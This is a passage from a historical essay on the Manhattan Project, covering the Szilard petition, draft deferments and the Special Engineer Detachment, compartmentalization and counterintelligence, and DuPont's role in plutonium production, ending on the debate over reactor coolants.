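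The government had never relied on the German threat as a reason to build the bomb as much as the scientists did. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how the committee that supervised Groves was already discussing a Japanese fleet as the first target in May 1943. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb, and Groves said he had heard of no one. They agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to continue the project. This exchange, recorded at the time, suggests that the doubts at Los Alamos had not grown large enough to worry Groves.

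### The Szilard petition

Chicago had finished most of its work by 1945, so its scientists had more time to argue. The younger ones organized seminars despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. In June a committee under Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Refugees disagreed about this. Franck and Szilard signed the committee's report, while Fermi sat on the four-man panel of scientists that rejected its advice and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

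Szilard, who was already on bad terms with Groves, then wrote a petition to President Truman. The first version, dated 3 July and reprinted by Atomic Archive as *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked him not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It got 59 signatures. On 4 July Szilard sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and told colleagues in his *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations".

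Szilard rewrote the petition to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. It also asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding, even if Japan did refuse. The petition is dated 17 July, the day after the test in New Mexico, and has 70 signatures, including Szilard's.

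Little in the signatures suggests a refugees' protest, since only two of the 70 signers, Szilard and Wigner, are on the museum's list. About a third of the signers were junior scientists, research assistants or technicians, and two were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment. At least twelve worked in biology or health. A few, including the assistant director Walter Bartky and the head of the biology division, held senior posts.

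Neither Truman nor his Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's page on the *Szilard Petition*. Szilard later wrote that he had not expected to change the decision but wanted scientists to go on record against it (Indiana University). Officials afterward drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published details of the lists, suspects they were used for retaliation.

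The petition is good evidence that people cared how the government used the bomb, but poor evidence that they wanted to stop work on it. The signers asked for conditions on its use and did not threaten to resign. Their laboratory in Chicago had also largely finished its part, so a strike there would have come too late to matter.

### Why most people stayed

Rotblat asked colleagues, both before and after he left, why they kept working on the bomb. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate over the bomb's use should wait until after the test. Others believed a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work, but he had left on principle and was not a neutral judge of those who stayed.

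Near the end of his life, Feynman gave a less calculated explanation. He told the BBC, with some regret, that in the race to finish he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. This fits the timing, since only ten weeks separated Germany's surrender from the test and Los Alamos was working faster than ever.

The German surrender is also an imperfect test of motives, because the war with Japan continued for three more months and gave people another reason to stay. Those who wanted to leave could not simply return to a university and resume their research. Men who left the project could also lose their draft deferments.

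## Draft deferments, soldier-scientists and limits on changing jobs

Draft boards granted occupational deferments to men whose work was essential, so a deferment covered a man only while he stayed in that job. The draft therefore threatened to take the project's young scientists away, but it also discouraged them from leaving.

### What a draft board had to know

The Selective Training and Service Act of September 1940 created a national draft with a director in Washington and another in each state. More than 6,000 local boards, made up largely of unpaid volunteers, decided which of the men registered with them would go into the armed forces, and only an appeal could overturn a board's decision. The law did not allow deferments for a whole occupation, or for everyone at a plant or university, so an employer had to show for each man that his work was essential and that nobody could readily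 replace him.

Unlike a company that made tanks, the bomb project could not tell draft boards what its men did. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Draft and the Bomb (1942)*, describes the letters that OSRD officials wrote to the boards before the Army took over. Some boards suspected that the young men were dodging their duty, and the officials had to convince them otherwise without revealing the project. Even so, one letter to a Selective Service director in Missouri identified a man as a "cyclotron engineer" at the Metallurgical Laboratory. Wellerstein points out that anyone who had collected all the letters could have worked out which specialists the project employed and where.

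Norman Hilberry, an associate director of the Metallurgical Laboratory, suggested another argument for deferment. On 7 September 1942 he wrote to Harry Wensel at OSRD about the laboratory's research assistants and laboratory assistants, some of whom a board might reasonably think replaceable. Even the laboratory assistants could see what the project was trying to do, he wrote, and the enemy would learn a lot from any of them it captured. He admitted that the odds of this were small, and he did not want the project to become a haven for men avoiding service. He was also not sure that OSRD could use the argument. Explaining it to a local board would have meant admitting that the laboratory had a secret valuable to the enemy.

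According to Wellerstein, the trouble seems to have ended by October 1942, when Groves wrote a letter that in effect authorized automatic deferments for his staff. But in the Army's own history, the Manhattan District's historians write that by the spring of 1943 contractors were failing to get justified deferments for men in key positions, largely because secrecy rules stopped them from explaining the work. Groves had to support 31 young scientists and technicians individually. His 1942 letter may have persuaded some officials that the project mattered, but he had no authority over draft boards.

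### The rules tighten

Until October 1943 contractors could avoid many of these disputes by hiring fathers. Draft boards took single men first, and Selective Service had told them to spare married men who kept a home for children they had before Pearl Harbor. Under what the District's historians call a "hands-off" policy, contractors filed their own deferment requests and the District stepped in only for particular cases. Then the armed forces needed more men, and Selective Service changed its rules repeatedly.

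| Date | New rule | Consequence for the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 1943 | Boards began to draft fathers | Thousands of workers became liable, especially at Oak Ridge |
| 11 December 1943 | Selective Service ended deferments for men with dependents | A fit man of draft age now needed an occupational deferment |
| January 1944 | Boards could not defer men under 22 unless the state director made an exception | Many young scientists needed an exception |
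| May 1944 | Selective Service extended this restriction to men under 26 | More junior staff needed a state director's personal support |
| 21 February 1945 | Men under 30 had to be "indispensable and irreplaceable" | The District had to certify each man itself |

Once draft boards began taking fathers, the public pressed them to take young, unmarried men first, which made it harder for single men to stay deferred. State directors had been vouching for some of the project's men without knowing what the project was for, and they grew uneasy.

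The laboratories could not easily hire older scientists instead, because most of those with suitable training already had jobs in war industry. According to the District's historians, the processes were also so new that hardly anyone except recent graduates and a few professors understood them.

A change in the appeals system helped, however. Under a law passed in December 1943, appeals over occupational deferments went to the board where a man worked instead of the one where he had registered. The cases of men registered all over the country therefore came before a few appeal boards near Oak Ridge, Santa Fe and Hanford, and the District could tell these boards as much as its security rules allowed.

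### The District judges its own men

On 1 December 1943 the District gave up its hands-off policy and set up a review board of three Army officers at Oak Ridge. Contractors now sent their deferment requests to the District's new Selective Service section, whose staff had mostly worked in the draft system's state headquarters. The section screened the requests against the current rules and passed cases to the officers, who advised the District Engineer. He then made a recommendation to Selective Service. The section later opened branches in New York, Chicago and Hanford.

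According to the historians, the section judged each case as a state headquarters would have if it had known the secret facts. This was a sensible way to handle secrecy, because local boards could not check what a man did but could come to trust officers who knew and who sometimes said no.

To earn that trust, the District had to refuse to support deferments for conscientious objectors, men who were often absent, unauthorized strikers and men who had changed jobs without permission, however useful they were. Many of its suppliers also worked for other agencies, so officers surveyed their plants to find out which employees the District's orders required. The work covered 344 contractors and subcontractors. In June 1945 Selective Service headquarters compared 16 agencies that supported deferments. The District's own historians report that it came first in backing only deserving cases, though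 they cite a letter from headquarters as evidence.

Between January and May 1944, the District obtained exceptions for 566 contractor employees under 22, all scientists in research or operations. Seidel writes in *Scientists in uniform* that in February the War Department forbade deferments for men under 22 who worked for the Army or its contractors, and that boards then drafted some of the younger scientists. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the ban allowed exceptions or most of the 566 cases came before it.

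The District recommended more than 2,000 men under 26 for deferment between May 1944 and February 1945. From then until the end of August 1945, it certified more than 5,700 deferments for men under 30.

Draft boards called up 209 men whom the District needed but whose deferments it could not support under its own policies. The Army returned them to their old jobs as soldiers or as members of the Enlisted Reserve Corps, who could work as civilians while remaining under military control. According to the section's records, the District failed to keep only one draft-eligible employee whom a contractor needed.

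This is an impressive result, but the District counted its own failures. The section was only organized at the end of 1943, and its records would not list as a loss anyone the District was content to let go. One example is Rossi Lomanitz, a young Berkeley physicist who lost his deferment in 1943 after security officers objected to him. The historians themselves say that the District's strict criteria led to the induction of many workers.

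### What the 61,219 applications were for

From December 1943 to December 1946 the District approved 61,219 applications and forwarded them to Selective Service.

| Kind of application | Number |
|---|---|
| New applications that the District investigated and supported | 38,487 |
| Renewals | 13,560 |
| Applications that the District's area engineers sent directly to local boards | 8,572 |
| Applications for the District's own civilian employees | 600 |
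| Total | 61,219 |

Seidel's total of more than 60,000 deferment cases covers every kind of worker, including plant operators, craftsmen and employees of suppliers, although Seidel describes the cases as involving scientists at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Chicago and Berkeley. The total also counts applications, not people, so a man with one new application and two renewals appears three times. The historians give no separate total for scientists. Their clearest figure for scientists alone is the 566 exceptions for men under 22, which covers only one age group over four months.

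The District filed many of the applications to control its workers, not to keep them out of the Army. Of the 38,487 new applications, 14,904 were for men whom the armed forces had already rejected or would accept only for limited duty. In December 1944 Selective Service allowed boards to draft "job jumpers", men who left their jobs without the board's consent, even if they had previously failed to qualify for service. Requesting deferments for rejected and limited-duty men made it easier for the District to threaten them with induction if they quit. It used the same power against absenteeism, idleness at work and unauthorized strikes.

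This helps explain when the applications came in. Roughly 24,000 of the new applications date from February to August 1945, after the rule on job jumpers and during the strictest period for men under 30. The project's workforce was shrinking by then, so hiring cannot have caused the increase. Excluding the 14,904, about 23,600 new applications were for men whom the Army might otherwise have taken for full service.

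### The Special Engineer Detachment

Deferments protected people the project already employed, but they could not recover the many scientists and machinists who were already in the Army by 1943. The Special Engineer Detachment, created in May 1943, could take qualified soldiers from other units and receive the project's own men when draft boards called them up.

The Army could have discharged these soldiers and let contractors hire them, but the historians give two reasons why it did not. Discharging fit men in wartime to work on a secret project would have attracted attention and caused resentment, and the Army wanted to keep some specialists under military control for security. A soldier could not resign, and if he broke the rules he could face military punishment, whereas a civilian could lose his job.

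The District's historians give the Detachment an initial allowance of 334 men, while Seidel gives 675, in a headquarters and four companies. The lower figure is probably right for May, since the historians cite the original authorization and Seidel may be describing a later allotment. The Army eventually authorized 6,032 enlisted men and women for the District, but its strength peaked at 4,976 in November 1945. Both figures include military police, service troops and women soldiers, so the Detachment itself was smaller.

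The District's recruiters found the men by visiting Army camps and interviewing students in the Army Specialized Training Program, which sent enlisted men to universities. Colleges gave the District the names and draft status of graduating students, and private companies told it about former employees who had joined the armed forces. Most of the men at Los Alamos were mechanical, electrical or chemical engineers. About 29 percent had degrees, and some had doctorates.

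The first soldier-scientists reached Los Alamos in October 1943, and almost 475 had arrived by the end of the year. By 1945, 42 percent of the Laboratory's staff were in uniform, counting soldiers from other units. Groves had failed to put the senior scientists in uniform, but the draft had brought much of the junior staff into the Army.

The Army made exceptions to its ordinary routine to keep these men secret. Men at some sites wore civilian clothes. The Army also exempted the District from reports that might have made its soldiers available for overseas duty. In October 1944 officials realized that monthly personnel lists included a code for each man's specialty, which could have shown an outsider what kind of work the District was doing. They moved the lists to an office in Washington that handled secret units.

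The Army kept track of soldiers even after they left the project. It would not send them to Europe, or to any part of the Pacific where they might be captured, although it made exceptions for men who had not seen highly classified technical information. The men and their commanders had to report each change of address. This system addressed Hilberry's worry in 1942 that drafted assistants might fall into enemy hands.

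### A soldier and a civilian at the same bench

At Los Alamos, a soldier might do the same work and the same long hours as a civilian scientist of his own age, but he lived very differently.

| | Civilian with a bachelor's degree | Soldier in the Detachment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About $200 a month | Army pay by rank, plus food and lodging |
| Housing | A dormitory, or an apartment for a married couple | A barracks for about 60 men, with coal stoves |
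| Wife | Could live at Los Alamos | Could not live there or in nearby towns |
| Early mornings | His own time | Exercises, drill and inspection until the rules eased in 1944 |
| Leaving | Could resign, but might then face the draft | Could not resign |

Benjamin Bederson, a soldier at Los Alamos, recalled that a postwar offer of $6,000 was more than sixty times his Army salary, which would put his monthly pay below $100. Civilians had to pay for their room and meals, so the real gap between soldiers and civilians was smaller than the table implies, though still wide.

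Rules about wives probably hurt morale more. Major Peer de Silva, who was both the Detachment's commander and the post's intelligence officer, refused to let the Laboratory hire soldiers' wives, although a job there would have entitled them to housing on the site. According to the Army's official history, as quoted by Seidel, this "severely strained the morale of many junior scientists and technicians".

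Many of the men had gone straight to the project without basic training. Bernice Brode, the wife of a group leader, described a review for visiting officers in which they marched out of step, waved to friends and got the loudest applause. One general called them a disgrace to the Army. The men often worked late into the night and then had to get up at dawn for drill under sergeants from the regular forces. Eventually her husband and other group leaders got the drill stopped and the inspections relaxed so that the men could sleep.

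Other soldiers had little sympathy, since the Detachment's men were all noncommissioned officers and two-thirds were sergeants or higher. Seidel quotes Truslow as saying many enlisted men on the post tried to transfer into the unit.

George Kistiakowsky, the head of explosives, took the soldiers' complaints to Groves during a car ride to Albuquerque. Groves told him that a civilian had no business discussing Army matters. Kistiakowsky answered that the soldiers worked for him and, when that failed, threatened to resign. In August 1944 Major T. O. Palmer replaced de Silva as commander and let the Laboratory's groups recommend men for promotion. This removed one clear grievance, because the people who saw a soldier's work could now influence his rank. Seidel does not say that the threat caused the change, and the story of the car ride rests on Kistiakowsky's memory.

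At Oak Ridge the Army tried to make up for soldiers' lower pay. Kenneth Nichols, the District Engineer, recalled that it based promotions on the jobs men did, supplied maids to clean the barracks and gave the men an allowance for the civilian cafeterias. He thought most were glad not to be overseas, although some resented working beside better-paid civilians. Most of the soldiers probably compared their posts with serving in the infantry, but the drafted scientists could also compare them with the civilian jobs they had held a few months earlier.

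The work itself offered soldiers things that other Army postings could not. Val Fitch, who came to Los Alamos as a soldier and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1980, said that working with superb physicists so early influenced him profoundly. Soldiers who ran calculating machines for Feynman worked much better once he got permission to tell them what the numbers were for. Many of these men gained an education from the project, and some later returned to Los Alamos as civilians.

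### The price of quitting

Civilians could leave, but the government made it difficult. Anyone who quit without a certificate of availability had to wait 60 days for a new job under War Manpower Commission rules. In August 1943 the District opened exit interview offices, which tried to persuade people to return to their old jobs or take others on the same site. From December 1944, a man who left without his draft board's consent also risked being drafted.

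Construction workers at Hanford still quit despite these rules. In the spring of 1944, resignations outnumbered dismissals by about three to one. Only 14 percent of those who resigned said they were going to another job, but the true share was probably higher because the 60-day rule gave workers a reason to hide it. Another 26 percent said they were ill, 19 percent said they were moving elsewhere, and 6 percent left for military service.

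Higher take-home pay kept these workers in their jobs better than rules did. On 1 August 1943 DuPont cut Hanford's construction week from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice. Workers lost overtime pay, and turnover among electricians, steamfitters and other scarce tradesmen rose sharply. Groves ordered a 54-hour week in September, and turnover then fell and recruiting improved. The District's historians conclude that longer hours with more take-home pay often worked better than exit interviews or big recruiting drives.

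The risk a scientist took by resigning depended mainly on his age. The draft rules that the District worked under covered men up to 37. Oppenheimer turned 39 in April 1943, and Fermi and Kistiakowsky were older still, so draft boards had little power over them. The 60-day wait would not have deterred a professor whose university was keeping his post open. A 24-year-old graduate risked much more, because resigning removed the grounds for his deferment and another laboratory would have needed a draft board's agreement to keep him. Kistiakowsky could threaten to resign over how the Army treated his staff, but the soldiers he was defending could not, and his young civilian staff would have taken a serious risk by doing so.

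## Compartmentalization and military security

In addition to the draft's limits on where a young scientist could work, compartmentalization restricted what he could learn there. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a U.S. government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes the Manhattan District's regulations, which allowed a person information only if he needed it for his job, and only as much of it as the job required. Managers were to divide their staff into small teams wherever possible, and no team could inspect or discuss another's work.

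Groves inherited this rule, which the NDRC had adopted in June 1940 to match Army and Navy practice. Even earlier, in 1939, refugee physicists had tried to persuade their American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission. OSRD applied compartmentalization mainly to research, while the Army extended it to almost everything. The District had contractors break up the blueprints for its factories so that no one could see the whole plan. Manufacturers had to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Officials gave workers in Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant a plausible but false account of what they were making.

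The rule also covered generals and members of Congress. The Secretary of War, Bush and the Army's chief of staff did not brief the leaders of the House of Representatives until February 1944, when the District needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year.

Project leaders compartmentalized the work to keep Germany from speeding up its own bomb program, prevent sabotage and preserve surprise. Groves gave another reason, which the scientists disputed. He later wrote that it "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting". In his view, the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy anyone's curiosity.

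Compartmentalization makes sense for a factory, where an engineer can specify each part before anyone starts work. It is much harder to apply to research, because no one can say in advance which result will matter to whom. At Los Alamos, for example, the latest nuclear measurements determined what the gun designers and chemists had to achieve, and the designers' results determined what the metallurgists had to make. Hawkins and colleagues write that nobody could anticipate many of these problems until the work was well under way. Neither an officer nor a chemist could therefore have listed in advance what the chemist needed to know.

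### The bargain at Los Alamos

Los Alamos's first recruits had insisted on free discussion, and the Groves-Conant letter of February 1943 made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy. Hawkins and colleagues describe the settlement as a trade in which the scientists could talk freely inside the laboratory but accepted harsher restrictions on their contact with everyone else. Limiting that contact was one reason for putting the laboratory on a remote mesa, where the staff had few chances to accidentally reveal something to friends or colleagues.

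At the laboratory, only "staff members", people with a scientific degree or equivalent training, had unrestricted access to classified information. Oppenheimer put David Hawkins, a philosopher from Berkeley who later wrote the laboratory's wartime history, in charge of day-to-day security. Hawkins worked with Manley and the chemist Joseph Kennedy, and the three met with the Army's intelligence officer. They dealt with badges, secret papers left on desks, and people who talked about their work in front of outsiders.

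The staff could not travel beyond a limited local area or have any contact with acquaintances outside the fence, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Nobody was satisfied with the definition of an emergency, although a small group thought the restrictions were too lax. The restrictions lasted about a year and a half, until the fall of 1944.

Soon after the laboratory opened, a rumor spread that somebody was secretly opening letters. Oppenheimer could not promise that this was untrue, so he protested to Groves's office, which investigated and found nothing. Many of the staff then urged the Army to censor the mail officially, apparently because they preferred open censorship to the suspicion of secret censorship. The Army began doing so in December 1943.

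### The colloquium

Bethe proposed a weekly meeting at which all staff members could hear about the laboratory's technical work. The governing board put Teller in charge of it, and it began in May 1943, according to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*. Hawkins and colleagues admit that it was the hardest of the laboratory's meetings to justify on technical grounds, since people could get the information they needed from group seminars and reports. Anyone who attended regularly would also have learned almost everything about the laboratory's problems and progress. Oppenheimer intended this, because he wanted the staff to feel jointly responsible for the whole job.

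Groves objected that the colloquium was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people would keep secrets better if they understood why secrecy mattered. Groves allowed the meetings for the sake of morale and unity, but he prohibited discussion of other laboratories' work and of production schedules. Speakers also left out details that would have interested an enemy more than a scientist, and sometimes omitted the numbers.

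The governing board also asked Bush to get a letter from President Roosevelt that thanked the scientists and stressed the need for secrecy. Oppenheimer read the letter aloud at a colloquium in early July. In *Roosevelt's letter to Groves*, the President wrote that he was sure the scientists knew why they had to work under "very special restrictions", and he asked Groves to pass his thanks to the leaders of each important group.

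It is hard to measure how much the colloquium contributed to the bomb. The best evidence that knowledge improved the work is that Feynman's soldiers made more progress once he could explain their calculations to them. They were only one group, but their progress contradicts Groves's claim that ignorance made people efficient. Groves could have ended the colloquium at any time, but he did not.

### Barriers between the sites

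Free discussion within Los Alamos gave Groves a reason to separate the laboratory more completely from the others. Wellerstein explains that information could go to Los Alamos but was generally not supposed to leave. No one could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

In June 1943 Groves met Compton and Oppenheimer to decide what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. They agreed that the two laboratories could exchange only information that would help the work at both. Specified people could discuss chemistry, metallurgy and some nuclear measurements by letter or when Los Alamos representatives visited Chicago. They could not discuss weapon design, the design or operation of the production reactors, or the schedule for producing plutonium in bulk, so the Chicago scientists, who had learned how to make plutonium,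 could not ask how a bomb would use it.

People close to Groves criticized these barriers, as did people in the laboratories. Compton had already suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be free of compartmentalization. Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the June rules might be too strict. British officials who visited in late 1942 thought the work was already too compartmentalized to be efficient, and the Americans soon used the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them.

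Compartmentalization caused the most trouble over schedules. Los Alamos was supposed to have a bomb design ready by the time enough uranium or plutonium arrived, so it needed to know when that would be. Three of its members were entitled to estimates, but those they received in the summer of 1943 were vague, incomplete and contradictory. The governing board said it could not make any schedule from these and that unnecessary delays would certainly result. It wanted a full-time representative at Oak Ridge. Instead, after months of argument, the Army allowed Oppenheimer to visit the plants there in November. The problem eased in the spring of 1944, when material began to arrive.

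The board was arguing for more access, so it had reason to emphasize the danger of delay. The laboratory's worst setback, the failure of the plutonium gun in 1944, had a physical cause that better schedules would not have changed. Still, the laboratory spent its first half year planning around dates that other parts of the project could have estimated better.

### Condon resigns

Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned on 26 April 1943 after about a month at Los Alamos. He wrote to Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant "trying to do an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back". He also found the security policy morbidly depressing and thought he could do more for the war at Westinghouse.

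Seidel explains that Condon expected the rules to prevent effective contact with the other sites, whose work Los Alamos had to coordinate with its own. The colloquium, which began after Condon resigned, would not have solved this problem, because Groves prohibited discussion of other laboratories there. The June agreement with Chicago and the trouble over schedules suggest that Condon's fears were reasonable.

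Condon kept working on the bomb, however. According to the American Institute of Physics interview *Edward Condon*, he led the theoretical section of Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley from August 1943 to 1945. He could evidently tolerate compartmentalization there, but it seems he could not accept sharing responsibility for an entire laboratory without being able to find out what it needed to know, or living in isolation at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer never found a real replacement for him.

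### Szilard and Groves

Szilard made the boldest claim about the harm secrecy did, telling a congressional committee after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said compartmentalization had kept scientists from realizing they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, because the facts that pointed to this were in different compartments.

Nobody can test Szilard's figure of a year and a half, and his example seems to count against the civilian committees more than the Army, since Briggs neglected the British report a year before Groves took command. Producing the uranium also took enormous factories, which Congress and the Army would have had to pay for and build no matter when scientists understood the problem. Szilard's claim is better evidence that secrecy slowed the early decisions than that it delayed the bomb by that long. He also argued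 that compartmentalization did not work very well, since important matters gradually leaked anyway.

Szilard's quarrel with Groves was about authority as well as secrecy. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves recalled Conant's warning that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project and resented even Bush and Conant, because they were not nuclear physicists. In October 1942, soon after taking command, Groves drafted a letter to the Attorney General that called Szilard an enemy alien and proposed interning him for the rest of the war. Compton sent a hasty telegram, and Groves never mailed the letter.

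Groves had agents watch Szilard throughout the war, although security officials recommended ending the surveillance in June 1943. On 4 July 1945, the day Szilard sent his petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, Groves wrote to Britain asking for information about him. In the letter, published by Gene Dannen as *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, Groves said that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security".

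When Groves explained in 1965 why he had considered Szilard "a distinct menace to our success", he talked mainly about Szilard's influence on Wigner. Groves would give a lunch in Chicago to win Wigner's goodwill, and Szilard would undo it by visiting Wigner's office as soon as Wigner got back. Groves believed that the two men talked in "Hungarian Yiddish", because somebody would have overheard them if they had used German. The remark suggests that somebody was listening. Groves's story describes Szilard undermining his authority and includes nothing about giving secrets to an enemy.

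### Watching the staff

The District had its own counterintelligence corps, with eleven branch offices across the country. Some agents took jobs in project offices, laboratories and plants, and others followed suspects while posing as hotel clerks, electricians, tourists or gamblers. They carried hidden microphones and cameras with telephoto lenses. The bodyguards assigned to leading scientists were also counterintelligence agents.

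Oppenheimer himself was a suspect. He had given money to Communist-supported causes until the spring of 1942, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law had all been party members, although the National Counterintelligence Center says he never joined. Groves made him director when he had only an interim clearance from OSRD. On 29 June 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer investigating Soviet espionage at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party".

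Pash suggested replacing Oppenheimer or training a deputy who could take over, but he recommended instead warning Oppenheimer that the government knew about his past and giving him two bodyguards who would also watch him. Pash thought Oppenheimer would cooperate out of concern for his future and reputation. In July Groves ordered the clearance issued without delay, regardless of what Pash's office knew about him, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later admitted that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared him.

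In August Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend at the University of California had acted as an intermediary between scientists at Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory and the Soviets. He refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. The friend was Haakon Chevalier, a professor of Romance languages, and the university dismissed him. The National Counterintelligence Center now considers it unlikely that Chevalier passed on any secrets. Officials also used the episode against Oppenheimer in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance.

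Younger scientists did not have Groves's protection. Early in 1943 agents learned that Communists and sympathizers at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information through party members to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and assigned them to nonsensitive posts where it could watch them.

Rossi Lomanitz, who lost his deferment that year after security officers objected to him, fits this pattern. He was a former student of Oppenheimer's and was active in the Federation of Architects, Engineers, Chemists, and Technicians, a union then trying to organize the laboratory. Oppenheimer had told Pash that an official of this union had recruited the intermediary, so the union was also under suspicion. This makes it hard to tell how much the officers feared spying and how much they disliked Lomanitz's politics and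 union work. The government never charged him with espionage. Drafting a suspect let the officers remove him without a trial, at which prosecutors would have had to produce evidence about a secret project.

The Army did much the same at Chicago. When it learned that a Soviet agent had contacts at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the laboratory dismissed the employees involved. One of them, apparently Clarence Hiskey, was a reserve officer whom the Army called up and sent to northern Canada. Agents found and confiscated secret papers in his baggage and had him moved to the Pacific. In his case, good evidence supported the suspicion.

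### Unions and meetings

Security rules also prevented most of the project's workers from organizing. Under federal labor law, a union could petition for an election at a workplace, which could lead to public hearings and investigations. The Manhattan District's historians write that the National Labor Relations Board agreed to suspend some petitions and that officials persuaded the unions to withdraw others. In 1944, for example, two craft unions petitioned to represent workers at one of Oak Ridge's enrichment plants, and the petitions went on hold.

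The District set up its own grievance system in place of union procedures. Its officials also attended meetings of unions and other groups at Oak Ridge and reviewed their correspondence. These labor policies continued to affect scientific laboratories after the war. The Board held elections at Oak Ridge in August 1946, but that summer, at the District's request, it shelved petitions at Los Alamos and at Argonne, the laboratory outside Chicago.

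The restriction on unions probably mattered less to senior scientists than to technicians and plant workers. University laboratories did not usually recognize unions anyway, and a division leader could take his complaints to Oppenheimer or Groves. A technician had no such access, and wartime rules made it risky for him to quit.

### Germany and the Soviet Union

The District investigated more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of the leaks that agents traced came from carelessness or ignorance. Investigators found no Axis espionage against the project and no confirmed sabotage by enemy agents. Secrecy thus achieved its main wartime purpose, but compartmentalization may deserve only part of the credit, because it limits what a spy can learn once inside, and the District never found a German spy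 inside.

Soviet espionage was more successful, above all at Los Alamos, and American agents discovered this only after the war. Fuchs, the young physicist Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist, all passed on secrets. Groves's defenders can argue that the laboratory with the freest discussion lost the most. This is a serious point, because a spy who attended the colloquium could learn about work far from his own. But Fuchs worked on implosion theory, and his job required him to know much of what he gave away. Greenglass probably wasn't allowed to attend the colloquium. Information also leaked from Berkeley and Chicago, where compartmentalization was stricter.

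The project finished the bomb before Japan surrendered, but too late for the war against Germany, the enemy that had led most of the scientists to join. Some people take the bomb's completion before Japan's surrender as proof that the security rules were workable, but no one can know whether freer discussion would have produced it in time for the war against Germany. James Franck, who had run Chicago's chemistry under these rules, conceded in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and had needed to be. But he said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted scientific talent and lost time.

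## Chicago scientists and DuPont engineers

Many scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago blamed the lost time on DuPont as well as on secrecy. Late in 1942 Groves chose DuPont to design, build and run the plutonium plants. The Chicago physicists had invented the process and expected to direct its development. Instead they became advisers to a company that many of them distrusted, and some of the most important threatened to leave.

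### Why Groves chose DuPont

Before turning to DuPont, the Army hired the engineering firm Stone & Webster in the summer of 1942 to build the first plants with the laboratory. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, a long memorandum of complaints, Szilard (1944) says that practically all the informed scientists thought the firm lacked suitable engineers, and that officials took four months to agree.

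Compton himself suggested DuPont that August, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. Most American chemical companies hired subcontractors, but DuPont designed, built and ran its own plants, so one firm could be responsible for the whole job. During the First World War it had built a huge gunpowder plant near Nashville, with a town for 30,000 workers. The plutonium plants needed that experience because of their scale. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* gives a planned output of about a pound of plutonium a day. By September 1943, laboratories had made about four-millionths of a pound.

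DuPont first agreed to build only a chemical plant for extracting plutonium. On 31 October 1942 Groves asked it to take on the reactors too, and said the outcome of the war might depend on its answer. The company hesitated because it knew nothing about chain reactions and was short of technical staff. After a week's review of the Chicago research, its officials told Groves that regular production might begin in 1945 if everything went well, but the odds were poor. He issued a letter of intent anyway on 1 December, the day before Fermi's reactor first worked.

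The government agreed to pay all of DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders wanted to avoid another accusation of profiteering. The government would also own any patents and cover any losses. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, said the company did not intend to stay in the weapons business after the war. According to Time's *How to Make a Buck*, the contract took so long to close that DuPont had only just collected its dollar when it agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb.

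DuPont insisted on complete control. Groves and Compton welcomed this because it spared them from coordinating a university with an industrial firm. It also meant that DuPont would decide how to build the physicists' reactor.

### Helium or water

A reactor that makes plutonium in large amounts also produces a great deal of heat. Fermi's first reactor reached only 200 watts and had no cooling system, while each Hanford reactor was to run at 250 million watts. The coolant had to carry off this heat without absorbing too many of the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going, and no substance was ideal.

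| Coolant | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Helium gas | Did not react with uranium or graphite | Needed an airtight shell and large blowers |
| Ordinary water | Plentiful, and allowed a reactor to be built quickly | Absorbed neutrons and corroded uranium |
| Liquid bismuth, a metal | Promised fast plutonium production | Became intensely radioactive |
| Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen | Absorbed few neutrons | Would take about two years to make in sufficient quantity |

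The laboratory's official plan was to use helium as the coolant. Wigner, who had trained in chemical engineering, preferred ordinary water, but he had only one engineer to help him. Szilard says that a directive of September 1942 required the laboratory to drop any cooling system that could not deliver useful amounts of plutonium by the spring of 1944. He says the water design survived because people disobeyed the directive.

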